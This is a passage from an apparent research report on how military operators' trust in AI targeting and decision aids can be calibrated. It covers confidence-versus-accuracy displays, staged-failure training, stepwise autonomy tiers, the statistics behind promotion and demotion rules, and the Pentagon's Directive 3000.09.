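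In experiments by Sarter and Lu and by Shaw, feedback improved students' view of the automation but brought little or no gain in performance. Wiczorek and Meyer found a gain in performance without any change in trust. A military that tests a combined display should therefore judge it mainly by the decisions operators make.

### A prototype that calculates the gap

CRiDiT, a chatbot prototype built by Ding and colleagues, is closer in design to the combined display because it continuously estimates both sides and acts on the difference. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, five in each field, over 144 logged steps. At each step, the participant sent a request, read the chatbot's response, accepted or rejected it, and rated its reliability and predictability, the importance of the task and their self-confidence. The software combined the decision and ratings into a score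 for the participant's trust between 0 and 1. The decision had about 85% of the weight, so the score mostly measured reliance.

The score for the machine came from people too. Without the participants' knowledge, an observer introduced faults into some of the chatbot's responses and prompted it to correct or explain others. The observer marked each event as good or bad for the machine's trustworthiness and rated its seriousness, and a formula turned these judgements into a score. Nobody measured how accurate the chatbot's answers were. A "gap" in CRiDiT is therefore the difference between a participant's behaviour and an observer's opinion, and it cannot show whether anyone's trust matched the chatbot's real performance.

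In one session, a participant with no legal background started with a trust score of 0.66, against 0.93 for the machine. The first injected fault lowered the machine's score to 0.73, but the participant's trust rose to 0.88 after the faulty response. A second fault lowered the machine's score to 0.49, so the software recorded over-trust of 0.38. At the next step the participant's score fell to 0.65. The participant had noticed the second fault as soon as they could, but the observer had entered it before the participant saw the response. A combined display could also wrongly record over-trust if the computer received information about a failure before the crew did.

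The observers' corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases in which a participant was over-trusting, because the observer counted each correction as evidence in the machine's favour, which raised the machine's score. The participants' trust went up in three of the six cases. Fixing the machine is a good way to deal with over-trust if someone can do it, and a software team could retrain a classifier between deployments. But a crew that discovers mid-mission that its classifier fails in fog has to lower its trust instead.

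CRiDiT did little to correct over-trust. When participants over-trusted the chatbot, a standard message told them to verify the output carefully because the system could make mistakes. This warning alone left the trust score unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Participants also did not react to most of the injected faults, since their trust scores stayed the same after 16 of 25.

Ding and colleagues identify faults in their own design that a weapon display could easily repeat. The machine's starting score came from a test of general knowledge instead of the task at hand. That score was so high that all 15 sessions opened with a finding of under-trust before the participant had typed anything. They propose starting from evidence about the same type of task, or leaving the status undefined until there is enough evidence.

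The thresholds Ding and colleagues set also failed to reflect risk. They gave the legal tasks the strictest threshold because mistakes there seemed most serious, but gaps in those sessions happened to be smaller, so the legal tasks got the fewest flags. Across all three fields, the software flagged 103 of 144 steps for action, or 72%. Getting that down to half would have required a threshold two to four times as high. Operators would soon learn to ignore a flag that was on for most of a shift, as they do with alarms that are usually false. Ding and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the uncertainty in the estimates or to the usual spread of gaps. A rule based on the plausible range would partly do this.

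The design's remaining fault was its choice of remedy. It prescribed explanations for over-trust, but explanations that added background raised participants' trust seven times out of ten and did not improve the machine's score. They narrowed the gap between trust and score in only one of the four cases of over-trust. There were very few cases, and observers chose when to step in, often just after a participant's trust had fallen, so the comparison cannot establish which remedy works. It does give a reason to test the remedies separately before building them into a display.

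The operator also can't tell from the size of the gap why confidence and accuracy differ. Some participants wrote malformed requests, and the poor answers that followed counted against the chatbot. Someone scoring the equipment on USS *Vincennes* could similarly have blamed it for the misleading military identification code, which probably came from an operator's range setting. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should keep the evidence behind each score. A weapon display that did this would let the operator open the 40 checked cases and see whether the ten errors had anything in common.

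### How the figures could mislead

Showing operators the system's accuracy beside their own confidence may change their confidence for the wrong reason. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 online participants in the United States predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their self-confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average stated confidence was also about 80%. Without help, participants were right 64% of the time.

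Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence while they worked with it, and remained closer to it than at the start after the AI was removed. Their accuracy did not change. About three-quarters of them were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. At the start, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident, but this relationship disappeared once they worked with the AI. The shift in confidence was about as strong in participants who only watched the AI decide as in those who took its advice, which is a concern for operators who supervise a weapon and seldom intervene.

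Collecting the operator's rating first does not fully solve this. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate their self-confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer, but the AI's confidence on earlier questions still affected later ratings. Telling participants after each question whether they had been right reduced the shift from about 0.5 standard deviations to about 0.3. A combined display should therefore show the operator's self-confidence next to the operator's own results, because a high figure for the software may otherwise make a mediocre operator feel more competent.

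The same process could make the trust rating unreliable as a measurement. The display is meant to move an operator's trust towards the software's verified accuracy, but an operator who has memorised "75% in fog" can enter 75% every time without noticing anything about the software. The gap between the rating and the recorded accuracy will then be zero, and it will stay zero until the record is updated, even if an enemy decoy has halved the software's actual accuracy. Occasionally asking about conditions for which the operator has not yet seen a figure would show whether the operator understands the software or is repeating a number.

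Li and colleagues also suggest designers could pair overconfident people with an AI that expresses less confidence. In a weapon, this might mean showing two operators different figures for the same label. An operator who found out would have good reason to stop trusting the display, so it is safer to show everyone the verified figure.

Designers may want to explain the system's output when an operator's trust looks wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested what explanations add by giving 27 people visual pattern puzzles. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each of the last two steps.

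| | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 50% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 49% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. A combined display that recorded confidence only at the end would have shown an increase unrelated to performance.

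Explanations worked much better on verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. In that experiment, 80 people worked with an AI that was right on 60% of the questions. Those who saw its answer with a language model's written explanation were right 73% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw only the answer and 47% for those who saw probabilities. The group given explanations also corrected nearly half of the AI's mistakes. Perhaps people could follow a verbal argument and find the weak step, but had little to test in a fluent description of a visual pattern. Identifying a vehicle in a blurred image seems closer to the visual puzzles, while working out from intercepted messages whether a building is a headquarters is more like the logic questions.

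The visual puzzles also provide some support for prescribing a response instead of leaving it to the operator. In a further experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities for each possible answer were right 61% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to answers they had already collected. The rule took the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been right 70% of the time. The rule still needs a test on new answers, but the result suggests that people did not make the best use of the useful information they had.

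Fatigue can distort both of the operator's ratings. In the sonar experiment, 36 trained military personnel stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched for threats several times, using software that circled possible targets. They found about 80% of the main targets throughout. Their confidence in correct detections hardly changed, but their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 out of 5 when they were rested to 2.46 in the last session, so confidence became a worse guide to which detections were real.

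The participants' trust in the software fell over the same period, from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, although the software's behavior did not change. A combined display would have shown the gap between confidence and accuracy changing, and might have led an engineer to look for a fault. The final session was also the participants' third with the software, so growing familiarity with its mistakes may account for some of the decline. A display could record, next to each rating, how long the operator has been awake, and a commander could then treat a tired operator's confidence more cautiously even while detection rates hold up.

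### Time, effort and honesty

Operators often have no time to rate their confidence during an engagement. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and answering a pop-up question about trust would have used some of it. But most of the combined display doesn't have to run during an engagement. At the start of a watch, an operator could estimate the software's accuracy under a handful of conditions and then see its recorded accuracy for each. During an attack, the display would only have to detect the conditions and show that this type of label requires a second check. If there is no time for that check, the operator needs a rule, set in advance, on whether to hold fire.

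The effort of rating is easier to deal with than the shortage of verified outcomes. If each rating takes five seconds, rating all of the 1,000 tracks in a busy shift would take 83 minutes, but rating a random 20 would take less than two. Twenty ratings give a fair idea of an operator's average trust. If ratings typically vary by ten points, the average of 20 will usually be within about four or five points of the average of a much larger number.

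It is harder to get operators to answer honestly. If superiors judge them by the gap, operators can easily look good by entering whatever figure the software's record shows. A scoring rule such as the Brier score can help, because honest answers give the best expected score. Lower Brier scores are better, and an operator who believes that the software is right 70% of the time can expect a score of 0.21 for entering 70%, but 0.25 for entering 90%. This only works for operators who care more about the score than about the other consequences of their answers.

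Those consequences could be serious. If an operator approves a strike after recording 60% confidence in a "hostile" label, and investigators later find that the target was a school bus, the rating would be evidence that the operator went ahead despite doubts. Operators who foresee this will learn to enter a high number whenever they approve and a low one whenever they refuse, so the ratings will only repeat their decisions. A military could keep individual ratings out of promotion and disciplinary files and give commanders only unit averages. But it could hardly promise to withhold the ratings from an inquiry into civilian deaths, which may be a reason to collect trust ratings for types of case at the start of a watch instead of for each strike. The sonar operators' confidence ratings raise a milder version of the problem. They affect what the navy sends, so an operator who wants a second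 look at an object has a reason to overstate their confidence.

### During the mission or after it

A review after the mission avoids many of these problems. Operators have time to think, and a reviewer can show them their earlier estimates next to what happened. The estimates need to be saved because people who know the outcome tend to misremember what they expected. The reviewer can also go through individual errors and look for a pattern, which prepares operators better for the next foggy night than a percentage does. But a review comes too late to help the mission under review. If jamming starts halfway through a patrol, only a live display can warn the crew in time, and Sarter and Lu found feedback on the automation most useful for this sort of large and lasting change.

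Laboratory results support live feedback, but combat crews rarely get feedback as quickly as participants in these experiments. Wiczorek and Meyer note that most experiments with alarm systems give feedback after every trial and only a few give a summary at the end, although a summary is all that many real operators receive. Their own participants learned within moments whether each decision was right, as did Li and colleagues' participants in the conditions with feedback. Confirmation takes much longer in combat, so a "live" accuracy figure is mostly a record of earlier missions that somebody has had to review.

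A review of one mission can also mislead by chance. Suppose analysts check 20 of the software's labels from each mission, and the software's underlying accuracy stays at 90%. About one mission in eight will show no errors, and about as many will show four or more. An operator who adjusts their trust after each review will often be responding to luck, so the reviewer should add each mission's results to a running record and present that instead.

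It would probably be most practical for operators to give their estimates and see the record before a mission. During the mission, the live display would warn them only when conditions changed or a second check was due. The review would compare their estimates with the outcomes once analysts had confirmed them. Nobody appears to have compared this arrangement with a full live display in an experiment.

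Simulator exercises can fill some of the gap between the two, because instructors know every outcome and can report it immediately. Instructors can also stage failures without risk. In an experiment on people working alongside a robot, Legler, Langer and colleagues (2025) found that the control group tended to over-trust the system and disregard its failures. A feedback system combined with simulated safe failures showed potential to bring trust to a more appropriate level. Because the two were used together, it is unclear whether either would have been enough alone.

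## Whether stepwise exposure to higher autonomy improves calibration

Instructors can limit what a system is allowed to do while its operator is still learning about it. With graduated exposure, an operator supervises a higher autonomy tier only after experience or tests at a lower one. Each tier defines what the system may do without the operator's approval. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly recommends that militaries introduce AI in phases and train operators in both the human and the AI side of the team.

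### A ladder of tiers

For an air-defence system, the ladder might look like this.

| Tier | What the system does | What the operator does | If the operator stops paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Labels each track | Identifies the track and carries out any response | Nothing happens |
| Approval | Prepares a response | Approves or rejects it | Nothing happens, unless the operator approves out of habit |
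| Veto | Responds after a short delay | Watches, and cancels wrong responses | The response goes ahead |

Operators who move up through levels of autonomy could become better calibrated simply because they have seen more of the system's output. They might also have seen it fail at a stage when they could easily correct the mistake. Or the unit might have tested them before each promotion and held back those who trusted the system too much, which would improve the average at the top even if nobody had learned anything. (Selection may also explain the West Point cadets' good results.) If a programme combined practice, failures and tests and it worked, nobody would know which of them to keep. This matters because supervised practice takes months, while an instructor can stage two failures in an afternoon.

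There is a good argument for starting operators with a system that only advises them. An operator who identifies every track can compare their own answers with the system's, and the system's mistakes do little harm because nothing happens until the operator acts. The operator also keeps practising the manual skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

Operators' first experiences with a system may also have a lasting effect on their trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected participants' trust, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability, despite immediate feedback on their performance. Likewise, Rittenberg and colleagues' participants did not regain trust in an aid that had performed badly at first. This suggests that a military should introduce operators first to the functions that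 already work well and withhold unfinished ones until they improve, although operators who see only the functions that work well will see few failures.

### Practising with failures

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the effect of a single early failure. In their experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and repaired it once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. All the students had practised with an aid that was always right, but the researchers had explicitly warned them that it would not be perfect. In the main session, half the students saw the aid get its first diagnosis wrong. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong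 one.

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 students | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not seen a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, while the others opened 92%. The more thorough checking did not take significantly longer.

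However, most of the difference in errors comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by only one student. The extra checking continued through all four half-hour blocks, but the numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts, and a weapon operator might go for months between failures.

The students' trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while their checking stayed near its maximum. An instructor who looked only at the recovered ratings would have wrongly concluded that the students had forgotten the lesson.

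A staged failure may teach operators about only one kind of failure. In an experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 23 students used an aid to diagnose faults. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults to one group, while the other group was only told that failures could happen. When the alarm first failed in the test, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of all the students accepted it, with similar rates in both groups.

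Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that gave the opposite result. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system any more closely while the alarm was silent.

An operator could be excellent at the approval tier and still be unprepared for the veto tier. The approval tier gives operators practice mainly at rejecting wrong recommendations. Once they have only a veto, they also need to notice threats that the system has ignored, because no approval request will alert them. A training programme therefore needs to simulate missed threats as well as wrong labels.

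By the second time the alarm failed in Bahner and colleagues' test, the untrained students had caught up, with 22% of them overlooking the fault compared with 18% of the trained group. Experiencing one real failure had taught them about as much as the training. Outside a simulator, however, that first failure could lead to the loss of a ship.

A later experiment with a similar simulation tested 45 participants a week after training. They had practised for three and a half hours with automation that was fully reliable, that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, or that sometimes missed faults. Those who had practised with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis a week later. The groups' levels of trust differed after training, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. A single course of failure training is therefore probably not enough, and operators would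 need refreshers.

The most pessimistic assessment comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or in novices. It does not say that training is useless. The failure experiments are more consistent with the review than they seem. Many students in both spacecraft experiments accepted wrong diagnoses despite explicit warnings, and staged failures reduced errors without eliminating them.

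### Warnings and trust in a team

Training can also lower operators' expectations without showing them much failure. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tried this with 30 teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Each team had two participants and a pilot they believed was a computer program, but who was a member of the research staff following a script. Ten teams received "calibration training", in which they were told that the pilot was still in development and prone to malfunctions. During a practice mission the pilot was slow to reply, so a researcher told them to send the message again. Another ten teams practised with a pilot that shared and requested information promptly, and ten received ordinary training.

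In the missions that followed, the pilot sometimes misunderstood messages, and at one point a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards an enemy position while the pilot reported that it was on course. Afterwards, the teams with calibration training agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot", but there was no significant difference on a longer questionnaire. The teams that had practised with the prompt pilot overcame more of the pilot's failures than teams with ordinary training, but the teams with calibration training did not.

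Johnson and colleagues interpret the steadier trust as a sign of realistic expectations. That is possible, but they did not ask how often the teams expected the pilot to be right, so the gap between trust and performance is unknown. Trust that stays steady after a drone is hijacked may be poorly calibrated. The performance result is more useful, because it suggests that a unit with limited training time might gain more from rehearsing how to share information than from lowering expectations.

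### Runs of success

A promotion rule can work against failure training. If a unit promotes its operators after 30 runs without an error, every operator who reaches the next tier has just watched 30 successes in a row and may never have seen the system fail. Manzey and colleagues found that this kind of experience was the worst preparation for a wrong diagnosis.

It is less clear whether a longer run of success makes people more likely to follow a system's errors. In the same experiment, trust rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failure. But the longer run did not produce more errors. Six of the 44 students who saw five correct diagnoses followed the final wrong one, compared with five of the 44 who saw 20. Even 20 successes is a very short run compared with real operations.

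How consistently automation performs may matter more for calibration than how well it performs. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do two manual tasks in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the automation missed. In every ten-minute block, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some participants and nine of 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels.

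People whose automation alternated between high and low reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and whether that reliability was high or low made no significant difference. When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

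People learned little from automation that missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, probably in part because they did not know about most of the misses. A malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds, and participants got feedback only when they responded correctly. In Bahner and colleagues' training, by contrast, students wrote down every fault they noticed and an instructor told them how they had done. Operators probably cannot learn from a failure they don't know about, so time at a low tier will teach them less if nobody reviews the errors.

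Exposure may also affect separate aspects of calibration differently. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (March 2026) varies how much of a decision aid's output people see and how noticeable its errors are, then evaluates both the sensitivity and the calibration of their reliability estimates. The distinction matters for promotion to higher autonomy because an operator could learn after a week that the system does better in clear weather than in fog (a gain in resolution) while still overestimating its reliability in both.

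Failures that come too late can cause the opposite problem, a sudden loss of trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises research in which people begin by assuming that automation is perfect and then lose trust quickly when it errs. It also cites a pilot who thought a single mistake by a safety system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. An operator who meets their first failure at the veto tier, after a perfect record at the lower ones, might do the same. Staging failures early should reduce this risk, because the operator learns that the system can err and still be worth using.

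### Returning to manual control

Operators can also return to lower autonomy on purpose, to keep their skills. This would be a bad idea if each switch temporarily worsened their performance. In another experiment in the Navy report, 24 adults worked through ten minutes of manual control, ten minutes with one of their three tasks automated, and ten minutes of manual control again, and repeated this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the return to manual control, but with only six people in each group, they could have missed a small or moderate loss.

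Automating one task initially helped people with the others, but the benefit shrank with practice. People also did not supervise the automated task well. They noticed half of its small deviations when the task was steering, but only a quarter when it was managing fuel.

This experiment shows that short spells of manual control are probably harmless, but it had no comparison group without them, so it can't show whether they improve monitoring. The 1996 flight simulation that supported Bainbridge's case for regular manual practice is better evidence of a benefit.

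The manual periods should probably focus on the tasks the system normally does for the operator. In an experiment with 56 students on the same spacecraft task, Manzey and colleagues compared manual performance before and after two hours with an aid. Students whose aid had also carried out the repairs became slightly worse at stabilising the oxygen supply by hand, while those who had done the repairs themselves improved. No group got worse at diagnosing faults, perhaps because they had all kept checking the aid's diagnoses. An air-defence operator who approves responses all day may therefore stay good at judging the system's labels but get slower at carrying out an engagement manually.

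### Whether experience carries over to the next tier

Stepwise exposure is based on the assumption that the lower tiers are safer places to learn. The 56-student experiment tested part of this by giving each of three groups of 14 students a different aid. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the most automated one carried them out after the student confirmed. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, it misled six students in the diagnosis-only group, seven in the group with recommendations and five in the most automated group. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

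The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference between the aids. But there is no sign that the most limited aid was the safest. A diagnosis seems enough to mislead people, even if they do everything else themselves. The students with the most automated aid did spend less time checking, and they skipped more of the steps needed to verify the most complicated faults.

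Other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review had mixed results. Pilots dealing with ice did worse when an aid was wrong than when they had no aid, and the harm was greater if the aid recommended a response than if it only reported where the ice was. This fits what human factors researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes failures more damaging. One study failed to find this effect, but a critic has blamed that study's methods. In another experiment, participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it checked its diagnoses for longer than those whose aid only made recommendations. But the veto system gave them a fixed period to intervene, so they may have checked for longer simply because they had time to fill.

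The software's accuracy at the approval tier may not carry over to the veto tier either. An operator approving proposals one at a time can reject the strange ones before they have any effect, but at the veto tier each response changes the situations the system faces later. If the system fires at a decoy, it has one fewer missile for the next target, and the enemy learns what fools it. A record of correct proposals does not cover those situations. Cancro and colleagues make the general point that a supervisor cannot tell from accuracy on a test set whether the current case resembles the test cases.

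Hobbs and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a system's competence given how much authority it has and what its actions could lead to. On that definition, a targeting system with unchanged code can be trustworthy at the advice tier and untrustworthy at the veto tier. A unit that moves a system to a higher tier should therefore expect to rebuild much of the system's track record. One way is to run the higher tier in shadow, so that the software decides when it would have fired but a person still has to approve the shot.

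### How many successes justify promotion

Suppose that a commander moves a system up a tier after 30 checked engagements without an error. That sounds impressive, but a fairly poor system could manage it by luck. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, using the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

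p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n

After 30 error-free runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the system's error rate is 9.5%, and after 300 it is about 1%. The commander would need about 3,000 error-free runs to lower the bound to one error in 1,000. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass.

| True error rate | Chance of 30 runs without an error | Chance of 300 runs without an error |
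|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Almost none |
| 5% | 21% | Almost none |
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% |

A demanding test also fails some good systems. A system that errs once in 1,000 runs on average would fail the 300-run test about a quarter of the time. The commander could allow one error, but would then need about 470 runs to be equally confident that the error rate is below 1%.

The commander has to fix the number of test engagements in advance and count every error. If an error only resets the count of correct results to zero, the test is nearly worthless, because a bad system will eventually produce a long enough streak. A system with a 10% error rate will take an average of about 226 engagements to produce 30 correct results in a row, and will make more than 20 errors in the process.

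The calculation also treats the runs as independent and representative. Thirty flights over the same desert in the same week are closer to one test than to 30. If only one track in 100 is hostile, 300 correctly labelled tracks will include about three hostile ones, so the record will provide almost no evidence about missed threats. If analysts recognise only half of the system's errors, 30 apparently perfect runs are compatible with a true error rate of about 19%.

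For these reasons, it makes more sense to promote a system for particular conditions than as a whole. A classifier with 300 verified successes against drones in clear weather could move to the veto tier for those conditions but stay at the approval tier in fog.

### Testing the operator

A system's record in ordinary use reveals very little about the person supervising it, and it reveals less as the system becomes more reliable. If the system is right 99% of the time, 30 engagements will usually contain no errors. An operator who studies every label and one who approves everything without looking will then have identical results.

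The operator therefore needs a separate test with planted errors. An instructor might put 40 wrong labels among 400 in a simulator and require the operator to catch at least 32. An operator who normally catches 90% of errors would pass about 98% of the time, while one who catches 60% would pass less than 1%. The test also has to limit how many correct labels the operator may reject, because otherwise an operator could pass by rejecting everything. The planted errors should include threats with no label as well as wrong labels, because students who learned to catch missed faults still accepted wrong diagnoses.

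Operators can open the right screens and still miss what is on them, so a log of mouse clicks is not enough to show whether they checked the automation properly. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In the second experiment, 11 students made the same mistake. Five of them had opened all the necessary readings, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had just looked at. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

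An error-catching test measures reliance and skill, so measuring calibration requires an extra step. Before the test, the operator should estimate how many of the system's labels will be correct in each set of conditions. An operator whose estimate for fog is far too high over-trusts the system in fog, even if they catch enough errors to pass. They might do well in a simulator, where they are alert, but badly on a quiet night when they see no reason to check.

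The main weakness of any such test is that it makes people more alert than they would be in normal work. People who know that one label in ten is wrong will look harder than people who expect one in 1,000. Airport security partly addresses this by inserting images of fictional weapons into screeners' X-ray displays during normal shifts. An air-defence unit could do the same with simulated tracks, but it would need to ensure that no simulated track could lead to a real launch and that operators did not start to dismiss real threats as tests.

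### When to demote

Demotion should be quicker than promotion, because too much autonomy can kill people while too little usually causes delay. But a rule that is too sensitive would cause constant switching. If a unit demoted its system whenever it made two errors in the last 100 engagements, a system that was steadily right 99% of the time would trigger demotion in about a quarter of all 100-engagement periods. A running error count with a threshold chosen in advance is better. A single especially serious error, such as labelling an airliner hostile, could justify immediate demotion whatever the count.

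Some changes should trigger a return to lower autonomy before any errors appear. Hobbs and colleagues describe how aerospace engineers qualify a design once, however many units they build, as long as the design does not change. A software update changes the design, so a system should lose its approved level of autonomy until it passes its tests again. The same applies if the enemy introduces a new decoy or the unit moves to a different climate. Operators' approvals should also expire, since trust and skill both drift during months away from the console.

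Demoting a system to a lower tier of autonomy during an attack could be dangerous. An operator who has been supervising forty tracks with a veto cannot suddenly approve each response, let alone identify every track by hand. For the lower tier to be usable under fire, the unit has to practise demotion and decide beforehand which tracks the operator will handle and which the system will leave alone.

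### Evidence from the field

The best-known military example of stepwise exposure is Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It began with simulated dogfights and moved on to a modified F-16, the X-62A, which an AI flew against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The AI flew defensively at first, then offensively. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

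DARPA's test programme shows that a cautious sequence is practical, but it is weak evidence about calibration. DARPA counted 21 test flights, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software. Even if all 21 had been free of errors and the software had stayed the same, the true error rate per flight could have been as high as 13%. Safety pilots on a test programme are also specialists who expect trouble, so their vigilance is a poor guide to how an ordinary squadron would behave after a year of uneventful flights.

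Hobbs and colleagues, who include staff from NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, propose a scale that could help decide when a space system is ready for more autonomy. It rates technical readiness and trust separately, and distinguishes both from levels of autonomy, which describe how a person and a machine divide the work. A spacecraft could therefore have a great deal of autonomy and still be unready to use it. They also note that engineers cannot fully reproduce space conditions on Earth, and that a mistake in orbit could start a chain of collisions. The scale organises the evidence about a system, but they do not test whether using it improves operators' calibration.

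AI coding agents provide much more data, because their users choose the autonomy tier themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed hundreds of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

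Experienced users' shift away from approving each step looks like a natural move from approval to veto, although nobody had to pass a test before switching approvals off. Their extra interruptions suggest that they had not simply stopped watching, but the increase is partly a side effect of the shift, because users who no longer approve each step can object only by interrupting. People who had bad experiences may also have given up early, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. Most importantly, the figures do not include how often the agents were right, so the users' growing reliance might reflect justified trust, over-trust or impatience with approval requests.

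### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial appears to have compared operators who move up through the tiers with operators who start at the highest one and get the same amount of practice. A simulator trial could do this fairly easily by randomly assigning trained air-defence operators either to move from advice through approval to veto, or to practise only with the veto. Half of each group would experience staged failures, both wrong labels and missed threats, and an instructor would point out each one. All four groups would spend the same number of hours with the same software and see the same number of tracks.

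Promotion tests need a separate comparison, because operators who fail them get extra practice. Researchers could pair each operator who has to pass a test with another who moves up at the same time regardless of score, so that both get the same amount of practice at each tier. The results would have to include operators who never passed, or the tests would look effective merely because they had removed the weakest operators.

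A month later, all the operators would supervise the system for several long shifts and be able to veto its responses. The system would perform almost perfectly at first, then make a serious error, and later become less accurate in fog without alerting them. The researchers would count how many wrong responses the operators stopped, how many threats they caught unaided and how many correct responses they cancelled. Before each shift, the operators would estimate the system's accuracy in each set of conditions. The researchers would compare these estimates with its actual accuracy to measure both the gap and the resolution of the operators' trust.

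The trial would have to be large because the first serious error is the most informative event, and each operator can experience it only once. Suppose that 20% of operators would normally fail to stop that error and that a good programme would halve this. The researchers would need about 200 operators with the programme and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The four main groups could share these 400 people, since half of them would move to higher autonomy in steps and half would see staged failures. The pairs for the promotion tests would be additional.

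Stepwise exposure would be justified if operators who worked up through the lower tiers of autonomy stopped more errors than operators who started at the veto tier and saw the same staged failures. If staged failures helped both groups equally and the lower tiers added nothing, a military could skip those tiers and spend the time on failure training. If operators who worked up without seeing a failure let more errors through than those who started at the veto tier, the early successes would have done harm.

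## What military rules and treaty talks require

No major rule on autonomous weapons requires a military to run such a trial, or even to ask its operators how often they expect a weapon to be right. The three texts that deal most directly with operators are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, and a draft that states have been discussing at the United Nations. All three call for training, but only the directive is binding, and it applies only to the Pentagon.

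### The Pentagon's directive

The directive requires interfaces for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display could meet this standard by showing that the radar works and the launcher is armed, without showing how often the software's "hostile" labels have been right in fog.

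The directive sets stricter requirements for the weapon than for the person supervising it. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must establish that it has proved reliable under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, although the directive sets no maximum error rate. For operators and commanders, the military must provide training and doctrine that explain what the system can and cannot do. A unit can do that by running a course, without showing that its operators' expectations match the weapon's performance. Operators could pass a written exam and still expect 95% accuracy in conditions where the weapon is 75% accurate.

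Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding, and engineers have to test a system again after changing it. The timing of these checks depends on the weapon's progress through procurement, not on its operator's experience. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, but not from the testing and training requirements. Their operators have the least time to object. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

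Sari's (2026) legal working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets still cites the 25 January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, so the directive had probably not changed by then. American officers have to follow it, but the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it and no outside body enforces it.

### The political declaration

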